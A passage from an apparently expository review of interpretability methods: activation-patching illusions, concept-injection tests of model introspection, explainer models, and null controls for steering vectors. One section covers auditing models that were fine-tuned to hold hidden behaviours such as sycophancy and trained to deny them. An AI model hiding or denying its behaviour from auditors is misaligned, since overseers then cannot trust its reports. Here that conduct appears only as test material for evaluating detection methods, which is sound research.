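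Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the text stops just before that person's name. The model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks the order of the names, and the MLP in layer 8 played almost no part. Makelov's team used DAS to find a direction in that MLP that would make the model confuse the order. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, on average, while patching the entire MLP increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%.

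They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is the most worrying result for anyone who treats a successful patch as a discovery, because a random MLP has learned nothing about names. The information comes from elsewhere in the model, and a search over thousands of dimensions can nearly always find a direction that turns it into the desired output.

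### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to calling these directions illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the directions simply reflect the geometry of the network, and that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that everyone accepts.

Their example is the third unit of the toy network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify a genuine direction as illusory.

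This calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before patching. With that rescaling, the output becomes 5 and the honest direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse. The illusory direction also passes, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the honest direction's result. So the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's general point but not its footnote. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the test may be better able to separate them there.

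Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching along the learned direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that circuits often have several components that contribute to the same signal, and that three components of this strength would change the answer. In their second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only make the model return one answer.

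The deeper disagreement is about what the clean MLP contains. One could argue that it has two directions that both encode the order of the names and normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, and that rotating the toy network's hidden units would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. They find cancellation implausible because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP between two communicating components, including one with random weights.

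Whether the patched state occurs naturally matters more for evidence about the clean model than the choice of word. Grant and colleagues point out that movement along a dormant direction, by definition, departs from natural states. The patch may reveal what the network could do, as Wu and colleagues say, but still be a poor guide to what it does when it processes the sentence about Mary and John.

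### A part that does more than the whole

The GPT-2 result has an odd feature that turns out to be common. A direction inside the MLP had a larger effect than the whole MLP, although the whole contains the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. For a unit direction d and small changes,

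effect of patching along d ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

and the effects along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching everything, w·Δ. One direction can exceed the total only if the others add up to a negative number.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the output does not depend on anything that differs between the runs, so patching the whole state has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of +1/2, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1/2. This is the dormant pathway again. With w = (1, 1), patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and patching along the best single direction has an effect of 1.207. The extra 0.207 comes from moving the state along the second coordinate, which did not differ between the runs.

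A search that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. In a sentiment task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the model's last internal state in the usual way, by rewarding the probability of the desired answer. Patching along the direction it found moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. When they instead trained the search to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

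Patching the whole state is a useful reference because it involves no search. Comparison with it casts some doubt on a direction that Makelov and colleagues present as a success. They found the direction in GPT-2's residual stream, the running activation to which every layer adds, and they have independent evidence that the model uses it. But patching along it had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the full activation, so the 140.7% figure may be inflated even if the model does use the direction.

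The reference does not always expose an illusory direction. In the three-unit network, patching the entire hidden state and patching along the illusory direction both give 5, so there is no excess. The problem appears only when the researcher compares the direction with the first two units alone.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS matches a network's states to the variables in a hypothesis using a rotation, which is a fairly rigid map. With more flexible maps, researchers may be able to confirm almost any hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that some hidden state leads to each possible output.

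Roughly, the first assumption means that the hidden state identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can look up the values the algorithm would have computed. The second means that, after any swap of those values, the map can output a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. That state need not be one that any input would produce.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with Mary and John, using language models with random weights. They measured interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Accuracy reached 100% with flexible maps, although a random model can't do the task. This test is circular by the definition used earlier, because a network can pass it whether or not it implements the algorithm.

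Rigid maps have less of this problem, but they miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. As the network trained, simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map needed carries information about the network even when the accuracy doesn't. Reporting the accuracy of the same kind of map on a randomly initialised model would show how much of the score the map can achieve alone.

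### What changes when only the text remains

If the researcher keeps only the text the steered model wrote and has the clean model read it, the clean model's activations are reachable by definition, since any text that fits in the context window is a possible prompt. Any pathway that needs the edit to activate it stays inactive. In one experiment in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct copied a steered answer word for word on request, but its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones.

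States the clean model can reach may still be unusual. Strong steering often produces repetitive or incoherent text, which the clean model would seldom write or read. When the clean model reads flattery, we see how it represents flattery as a reader, which may differ from how it represents flattery when writing it. In the four-number example, a reply produced through u₃ could be identical to one produced through u₁, so nobody could tell from the text which had produced it.

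A clean reading also doesn't establish whether the direction is named correctly. When the clean model read answers generated by steering with the "evil" vector, its activations still projected strongly onto that vector, which responded to dread as well as evil.

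## When the edit serves as the answer key

In the circular tests described so far, a researcher edits a model and then mistakes the edit for a discovery. Other researchers deliberately use their knowledge of the edit to grade the model's answers. If a researcher adds a vector for "bread" to a model and asks it what has changed, the researcher already knows the right answer. Without an edit, researchers rarely know the right answer to a question about a model's internal states.

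These researchers are testing a detector, not studying the bread vector. The detector may be the model itself, a second model that explains the first, or a tool for auditing models. The test isn't circular, because a detector that doesn't work will fail it. But a detector can also pass by responding to something that only edits produce. For example, a detector that recognises injected sycophancy vectors is useful only if it also responds when the unedited model flatters somebody unprompted.

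### Asking a model whether it noticed

The best-known example is concept injection, the experiment described earlier in which Lindsey added a vector to a model and asked whether it detected an injected "thought" and what the thought was about. The systematic version worked like this:

1. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, Lindsey recorded the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about bread" (or whatever the word was) and subtracted the average activation for other words.
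2. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.
3. A second model counted the trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right word, and made the claim before using the word, so that the model could not have inferred the word from its own reply.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with no injection, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. In one failed trial, with a vector for "ocean" added, the model denied detecting anything and then mentioned that the ocean was calm.

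Naming the injected word is less impressive than correctly answering yes or no when asked whether a thought was injected, because a bread vector makes a model likely to say "bread" whether or not the model has registered anything about its own state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts the argument of Morris and Plunkett, who call this causal bypassing, meaning that an edit causes an accurate report without going through the state the report describes. They think the yes-or-no question is the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because a bread vector has no direct connection with the idea that someone has injected a thought.

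### The pull towards "yes"

There may be an indirect connection, though. Steering disturbs a model, and a disturbed model might become readier to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far an injection moves the model towards "Yes", using the logits (next-token scores) of the two answers:

shift = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with the injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without it

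They calculated this shift for a question about injected thoughts and for questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Their average difference was −0.006 logits, which is indistinguishable from zero, so there was also no constant gap that the correlation would miss, and the bias accounts for the whole effect in this model.

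Oddly, an appendix to the same paper repeats these two figures for a different sweep and presents them as confirmation that the model's "yes" was genuine. If the shifts match, the figures can't confirm this, because the model moves just as far towards agreeing that 1 + 1 = 3.

Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1. The same concept vectors, at the strength used in the main experiment, did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". Hahami and colleagues accept this result and suggest that the problem may not arise in models that are capable enough. They showed that the yes-or-no test fails in one small model, which is a good reason to distrust it in other models until someone has run the control on them.

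A low false-alarm rate can't show whether an injection makes a model say "yes" to everything, because false alarms are measured on trials without an injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B had a false-alarm rate of 0% on several versions of the prompt. A model that said "no" without an injection and "yes" to every question with one would have the same rate. The 0% rate does rule out a model that says "yes" whether or not there is an injection, as Gemma did before any chat training, when it claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one.

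The same researchers also traced how Gemma reaches its answer. They studied features, which here are the units of a separate network trained to imitate the model's MLPs. Just after the injection layer, a very large number of features each respond weakly to the disturbance. Together they suppress a smaller set of later-layer "gate" features, which normally push the answer towards "No". When the researchers set the gates back to their undisturbed values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

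A single direction that means "yes" can't explain the model's reports, because in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a thought both when the researchers added the first vector minus the second and when they added the reverse. But the circuit alone doesn't rule out the objection that the injection biases the model toward "yes". A mechanism that stops promoting "No" whenever something disturbs the activations could plausibly produce such a bias. A useful test would be whether the same injection turns off the same gates when the model is asked a question whose correct answer is "No", such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

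That question may also be too easy to be a good control, since it is hard to shift an answer the model is nearly certain of. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tried harder control questions on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored. With the default prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how introspection might work, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

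Answers to plain factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points under the same injections. But answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. A prompt that wrongly described the edit as fine-tuning worked about as well as the accurate one, so the model apparently can't identify what kind of edit was made.

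In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) wrote control questions that closely resemble the injection prompt. With strong steering at layer 30, Qwen3-235B reported detecting a feeling of having hands 29% of the time. It also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald found this last control hard to interpret and describe their earlier analysis of it as incomplete.

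They still conclude that some of the effect is real, because at the layers where the model reports its own injections much more often than another model's, no false question drew as many "yes" answers as the true one. That conclusion seems fair, but the estimated size of the effect depends on which false question's "yes" answers one subtracts, and no choice is obviously best.

### Pointing instead of answering

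Hahami and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model a choice. They show it several numbered sentences, add the vector only while it processes one of them, and ask which sentence has the injected thought. They put the vector on each sentence in turn, so a bias toward saying "yes" or picking sentence 1 can't raise the score.

With five sentences, at the best layer and strength, Llama 3B chose correctly about 65% of the time and the 8B model about 88%, compared with 20% for guessing. With ten sentences, averaged over layers and strengths, they scored 14.4% and 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. An experimenter can search for the settings at which a model is sensitive, but can't choose the layer and strength of a state that arises naturally.

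Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, also let the model answer that nothing was injected. Each model sees ten labelled tokens, and they either add a vector at one of them or leave the run unchanged. They read the answer from the model's scores for the permitted labels before it writes anything, so they don't need a judge. Averaged over six sets of labels, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters identified the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials and answered "none" on 63% to 89% of clean ones.

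The averages hide weak results, such as LLaMA-3.1-8B answering "none" on only 13% of clean trials when the labels were shuffled digits. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had localised best in a preliminary round, so the scores are for favourable concepts. However, the final test used concepts and tokens that were not involved in finding the mechanism.

In that mechanism, a group of attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. The later heads seem to find the position by attending to the token just after the disturbed one. Redirecting that attention to a different position changed the model's most frequent answer to the new position.

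These experiments answer the yes-bias objection well, because a general readiness to agree wouldn't lead a model to answer "sentence 7". But a model can locate a disturbance as long as the disturbed place stands out from its neighbours, so some critics have called the ability generic anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change in one's own activations counts as introspection if the report depends on the change, the model reaches the answer internally, and the report isn't a direct translation of the vector into words. They may be right to call it introspection, but an ability to spot anomalies will only help a model report natural states that are anomalous.

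### Detecting that something is wrong

It therefore matters how much the model can detect about the disturbance beyond its presence. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's usable replies reported detecting a thought, but Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer.

"Apple" made up 74.8% of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses. If the model could detect the vector's content even roughly, its wrong guesses might have been related to the answer, such as "cake" for "bread". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected.

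In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept word, unprompted, before they asked the question. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4, and the gain in naming was larger at every layer. They infer that the model detects an anomaly by one mechanism and then guesses its content by another.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, have some evidence that the model can recognize the injected concept. When they gave it a list of nine concepts, it picked "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time under the best prompt, though it never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the vector may have made the right option more likely without any recognition. Removing the vector before the question weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it, because the stored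 activations from the first exchange still carry the vector's effects.

If detection mostly does not depend on content, it will be hard to extend to natural states. An injected thought about bread is out of place in a conversation about neural networks, and the clean model would not have produced it. When the clean model flatters somebody, its activations are what its weights produce from the conversation, so there may be no discrepancy to find. A model could therefore reliably detect an injected sycophancy vector and still have no access to its own sycophancy.

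The indirect evidence mostly supports this pessimism. Lindsey also asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an attempt to get models to report injected states of pain and other emotions, and compares their answers with what they report from the text alone. A model named the pain in only one case, in 4 of 120 trials with the state injected and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The injected state made a detectable difference for only one emotion, under one wording and at one strength, where 8 of 120 reports indicated a change that the text-only reports did not.

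In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering a model along an emotional direction changed its numerical rating of its own state in the expected way, which meets a common definition of introspection. But during conversations, the rating was often more strongly associated with a probe for another emotion than with the probe for the emotion being rated. Asking for the rating also disturbed the state being rated. Someone who had run only the steering experiment would have concluded that the ratings were a usable measure.

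One of Lindsey's experiments is more encouraging because it tests a judgement that a model might make in ordinary use. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore seems to consult its earlier activations when it decides whether it meant something. Lindsey still needed an edit to reveal this, but unlike detecting an injected thought, comparing an intention with an output doesn't depend on an artificial state.

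### Training on the model's own disturbed runs

A researcher can produce any number of edits with known answers and use them as training data. Hahami and colleagues did this with the ten-sentence task. For each example they chose a sentence, a layer and a strength at random, added a concept vector to that sentence, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. Before training, Llama-1B scored 9.6%, no better than guessing. Afterwards it scored 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths, on concepts that had not appeared in training.

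This is a large improvement, and some comparisons in the same study indicate how far it extends.

| Training for Llama-1B | Finding the sentence (guessing: 10%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| Random noise vectors, random layer | 14.9% |
| Concept vectors, always layer 3 | 28.2% |
| Concept vectors, random layer | 60.6% |

A model that learned from noise vectors hardly improved at detecting concept vectors, and a model that learned at one layer did less than half as well when tested across layers. Since the skill transfers so poorly from one kind of edit to another, there isn't much reason to expect it to transfer to states that involve no edit.

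Hahami and colleagues claim one kind of transfer. They asked the trained models which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task the models hadn't been trained on, and Llama-1B's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The score before training was well below chance, and a preference for one answer wouldn't explain it. They swapped the two strengths in every trial, so a model that always said "1" would also get 50%. Training may have removed a tendency to pick the weaker injection. The best case is more encouraging, because the trained model was always right at some combination of layer and strengths, while the untrained one never did better than guessing. They leave transfer to natural settings as an open question.

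In *Steering Awareness* (2025), a model detected up to 95.5% of injections of held-out concepts after training and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The scoring relied mainly on a list of phrases, with a second check by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini received the correct injection status along with each reply, which may have made it more likely to accept vague answers.

Training doesn't necessarily create a new ability in these cases. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained only one constant vector and added it to every run. This raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points without causing false alarms. A constant vector can hardly contain a new detector, and the paper suggests that it mostly makes the model more assertive about reporting what it has already registered. If so, the training can bring out an existing sensitivity to disturbances but can't supply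 a sensitivity to natural states that the model lacks.

### Explainers that predict the results of patching

Models can also learn to answer questions about edits that researchers made in an earlier run. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with activation patching in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran Qwen3-8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained an explainer model to predict the result from the sentence, the location of the patch and the patched-in vector.

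They did the same for a change to the input. Qwen answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

| Explainer | Patching an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
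| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model is a rather weak baseline. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that half the patches changed nothing, so an explainer that knew Qwen's original answer and always predicted "no change" could score nearly 50%. This makes Llama's 54.1% look less remarkable, although the trained explainers weren't using that strategy, since they could also tell the two kinds of patch apart fairly well.

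Li and colleagues take Qwen's advantage over the other trained explainer as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. Some of the advantage may come from compatibility, because the explainer has to read a vector taken from inside Qwen, which Qwen can already process. In a related experiment on describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, a 70B explainer scored 63.9 when it had to learn the conversion between the two models' activations from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the conversion to align those activations. The 8B model scored 76.2 when explaining its own features.

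The hints involve no vector, and Qwen's lead is even larger there. But a copy of Qwen will tend to give the same answer as Qwen to a multiple-choice question, so it may succeed just by answering the question. That would be a useful way to predict behaviour, and one could reasonably call it privileged access, but the explainer wouldn't need any information about Qwen's internal mechanism.

The two tasks also differ in how directly they bear on the clean model. Removing a hint changes only the text, so both of Qwen's answers come from ordinary runs, and an explainer that predicts them is predicting what the clean model does. In the patching task, Li and colleagues average the activation over a block of layers and insert that average at every layer in the block. No ordinary run would repeat the same vector in that way, and we should be careful about such states for the reasons given in the previous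 section. Even a correct prediction here would be about how Qwen responds to an unusual edit.

An explainer can also be wrong about a vector in a way that is hard to spot. *Dreaming Vectors*, a blog post about a short student project, examines an explainer made by training a version of Gemma 2 9B to describe the model's activations in words. The student searched for a vector that would make the explainer report that Gemma was thinking about birds, while changing Gemma's final activations as little as possible. The explainer gave "bird" a probability above 99%. But when the student steered Gemma with the vector and asked for five animals, Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a lion and a giraffe. Another vector, found without limiting the change to the final activations, made Gemma list five birds.

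This means that an explainer's confidence is not enough to show that the model uses what the explainer describes. It doesn't show that explainers misread natural activations, because it worked reliably for only one concept and the student had to search for the vector.

### Planted behaviours

The last kind of answer key comes from fine-tuning, which is a more lasting edit. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as sycophancy (deferring to users' mistaken opinions), and then test whether an auditing method can find it. This calibrates the method, much as weighing a known mass tests a scale. A method that can't find sycophancy that researchers trained in deliberately is unlikely to find it in other models.

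Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, also built their auditing method from planted behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes any of these versions describe what it has learned. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours and extra training to deny it. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator using the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% for the next best method.

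The test models differed from the training models in their behaviours and often in how researchers had trained them, so this is real generalisation. But all the behaviours were planted. Shenoy and colleagues came closer to the natural case by testing whether an adapter can report a behaviour that was in the model before the adapter's training began. They started from an AuditBench model, planted other behaviours in copies of it, trained an adapter on those copies, and attached the adapter to the starting model. They tried this with two original behaviours, which the adapter reported 8% and 10% of the time. When the same behaviours were introduced after the adapter's training, the rates were 22% and 26%.

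They correctly emphasise that 8% and 10% are well above zero, the rate without an adapter. This is somewhat surprising, since an adapter might learn to treat anything that was always present as normal. The larger practical problem is that adapters often report behaviours from the training set on models that don't have them, and this is worst on the original, unmodified model. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have trouble telling which reports were true.

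Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They ran each pair on random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. When they steered with this difference, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking began to write about cakes in answer to unrelated prompts.

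An AI investigator given these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with fifty questions.

The traces look like a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can do better by keeping a constant, slight bias toward cakes. In two of three models, removing the trace made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of both, the investigators no longer reliably identified even the general subject. However, the mixing sometimes made the models learn the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

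A method can therefore do well on planted behaviours by detecting traces that natural behaviours don't leave. Suppose a new auditing method is equally likely to detect both natural and planted behaviours, only the traces of narrow fine-tuning, or nothing. Methods of the first two kinds would each pass a test on planted behaviours 90% of the time, and the third kind would pass 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the method detects natural behaviours rises from 33% to 49%. After a fail, it drops to 9%. More passes on models of the same sort would never raise this probability above 50%, because the first two kinds pass equally often.

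Minder and colleagues recommend planting behaviours more realistically, which would help by making the second kind of method fail more often. Shenoy and colleagues took some such precautions. In one group of training models, for instance, only 6% to 15% of the examples showed the behaviour, and the rest were normal conversations.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, replaced the planted answer with a measured one. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for their own purposes. To measure how each model's safety had changed from the original model, they gave it 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and had a language model score the replies. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

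The hardest test used models and categories that had not appeared in training. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Macro-F1 gives the three possible answers equal weight, so a method can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, macro-F1 | Gemma3-12B, accuracy | Gemma3-12B, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
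| Always the most common answer | 48.4 | 21.7 | 51.0 | 22.5 |
| Simple classifier on the activations | 45.0 | 39.4 | 47.1 | 33.1 |
| Standard adapter | 47.0 | 33.8 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| Yoshida's new adapter | 56.3 | 43.5 | 51.9 | 26.3 |

The new adapter, which processes the original model's activations separately from the changes due to fine-tuning, did best on Qwen. On Gemma, its accuracy was barely better than always giving the most common answer, and its macro-F1 was below that of random guessing. The standard adapter, the kind Shenoy and colleagues use, was less accurate than always giving the most common answer on both models. Results were better when either the models or the categories were familiar, but the simple classifier remained competitive, so the adapters' main advantage is that they can describe a change in words.

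These scores are not directly comparable with the 59% on AuditBench, because the task is different, some of the changes in safety were small, and the judge's errors affect both the training labels and the test. Yoshida and colleagues also trained their adapters on the measured changes, so we can't tell from the experiment how an adapter trained only on planted behaviours would do on the same 213 models. That comparison would need no new answer key, since they have already measured how each model changed.

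## Controls that show what the procedure finds by itself

A planted behaviour shows how often a method succeeds when there is something to find. To judge a positive result, a researcher also needs to know how often the method gives one when there is nothing to find, or P(pass | not H). The researcher can estimate this by running the whole procedure, from making the vector to computing the final score, in a setting where H is false.

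Suppose the real run scores T, and the researcher then does B control runs. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 320 runs, it is about 0.003.

Each kind of control covers only one way H could be false, and the pass rate may depend heavily on which way. Suppose a true sycophancy vector would pass a test 95% of the time, a warmth vector 90% and a random vector 5%. A researcher who tries only random vectors would calculate a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. But if v is equally likely to be a warmth vector or a random one when H is false, the pass rate in that case is 47.5%, and the ratio is only 0.95 / 0.475 = 2.

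| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any push of this size gives the result | v disrupts the output more than a random vector does |
| Random vector that changes the output equally | Any disruption of this size gives the result | v stands for a related concept, such as warmth |
| Vector for a different concept with the same effect on tone | The change in tone gives the result | v stands for another concept that nobody tried |
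| Shuffled labels when making v | The examples and the averaging give the result, whatever the labels | The labelled sets differ in more than sycophancy |
| Same network with random weights | The words and the architecture give the result without any training | Several incompatible explanations fit the trained network |

### Random vectors, and what to match

The simplest control works like this:

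1. Draw one normally distributed random number for each number in the activation, and rescale the list to the length of v. Call the result r.
2. Steer with r at the same layer and strength, on the same prompts.
3. Run the analysis unchanged, but look for r wherever the original analysis looked for v.
4. Repeat with new random vectors.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the researcher steers with r but then looks for v, the cosine similarity will be near zero, and v will seem to have passed. If they look for r instead, in activations stored from the same texts, they will find it every time, so the p-value is 1.

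Matching a random control vector to v by length is enough for tests on stored activations, because how clearly an added vector shows up there depends on its length and the noise. Tests of behaviour need a closer match, because later layers may respond strongly to a few directions and hardly at all to most others. A random vector might therefore change almost nothing in the output, and v could have a larger effect just because the model responds to its direction.

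For this reason, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match vectors by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities. If v has length one and the researcher adds it with a small strength c, then

KL ≈ ½c² × vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive those probabilities are to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.02 for the steering vector and 0.0002 for a random one. At c = 3, the KL divergences are 0.09 and 0.0009. To disrupt the output equally, the random vector would need a strength of about 30.

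Luo and colleagues choose each vector's strength on neutral prompts, without using the behaviour score, so that the KL divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. In Qwen3-14B, an anti-sycophancy vector raised the score of the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one by 4.23 logits. 320 random vectors with the same KL divergence raised it by 1.12 logits on average, or 26.5% as much, and none raised it as much as the anti-sycophancy vector.

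The average of 1.12 is surprisingly far above zero. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so effects proportional to the push would cancel out on average. The result suggests that disturbing this model in any direction tends to make it look less sycophantic. Without this control, researchers would have attributed that part of the effect to the vector being tested.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran equal-length, equal-KL and shuffled-label controls at 109 steering settings, covering seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls stayed near zero. Averaging may partly explain why this looks cleaner than the Qwen3-14B result, because Raj combined settings meant to raise a behaviour with settings meant to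 lower it. If random vectors always pushed answers the same way, the shift would count as a gain in the first group and a loss in the second, and would mostly cancel out.

Which quantity a study matches can also change its conclusion. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of calculating how active each feature of a sparse autoencoder is. They copied a group of features from one sentence into another and checked whether the model's preferred next word switched, for example from "is" to "are". In Llama-3.1-8B, patches made with the standard method switched 175 of 304 answers. When they gave the alternative patches the same total length, those patches missed 11 of these switches and produced one that the standard patches did not. When they matched KL divergence instead, the two methods agreed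 on all 304 answers. But on 24 inputs about gender in Gemma-2-2B, matching the length separately at each token brought the methods closer together than matching KL divergence did.

Zhang and colleagues matched KL divergence on the same inputs they were testing, which suits their aim of measuring the disagreement that remains after matching. In a null control, this would hide part of the effect. If v makes the model agree with users, the KL divergence it causes on sycophancy questions includes that change, so a matched random vector would have to change the same answers about as much. *SteerCheck* avoids this problem by using neutral prompts, and Raj avoids it by using prompts from the six behaviours not under test.

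### A vector for a rival concept

A random vector doesn't stand for anything, so it can't show whether v stands for sycophancy or for something close to it. To test whether v only changes the tone, a researcher could build a rival vector:

1. Collect pairs of honest replies, one warm and one plain, and compute their difference in means, w.
2. Adjust the strength of w until readers find the steered replies as warm as those steered with v.
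3. Run the rest of the procedure unchanged, and compare the sycophancy scores.

If w does as well as v, warmth may explain the original result. If v does clearly better, warmth alone does not explain it, although deference or enthusiasm might. It is hard to make a warmth vector that contains no sycophancy. Even the "warm but not sycophantic" answers described earlier scored fairly high for sycophancy.

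Luo and colleagues tested a rival explanation of their steering vectors, that the vectors make a model contradict the user. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They then steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model's answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method, so all four would have looked like successes if they had tested only those prompts. In three of the four, steering also lowered the score when the user was right, as we would expect from a vector for opposing the user.

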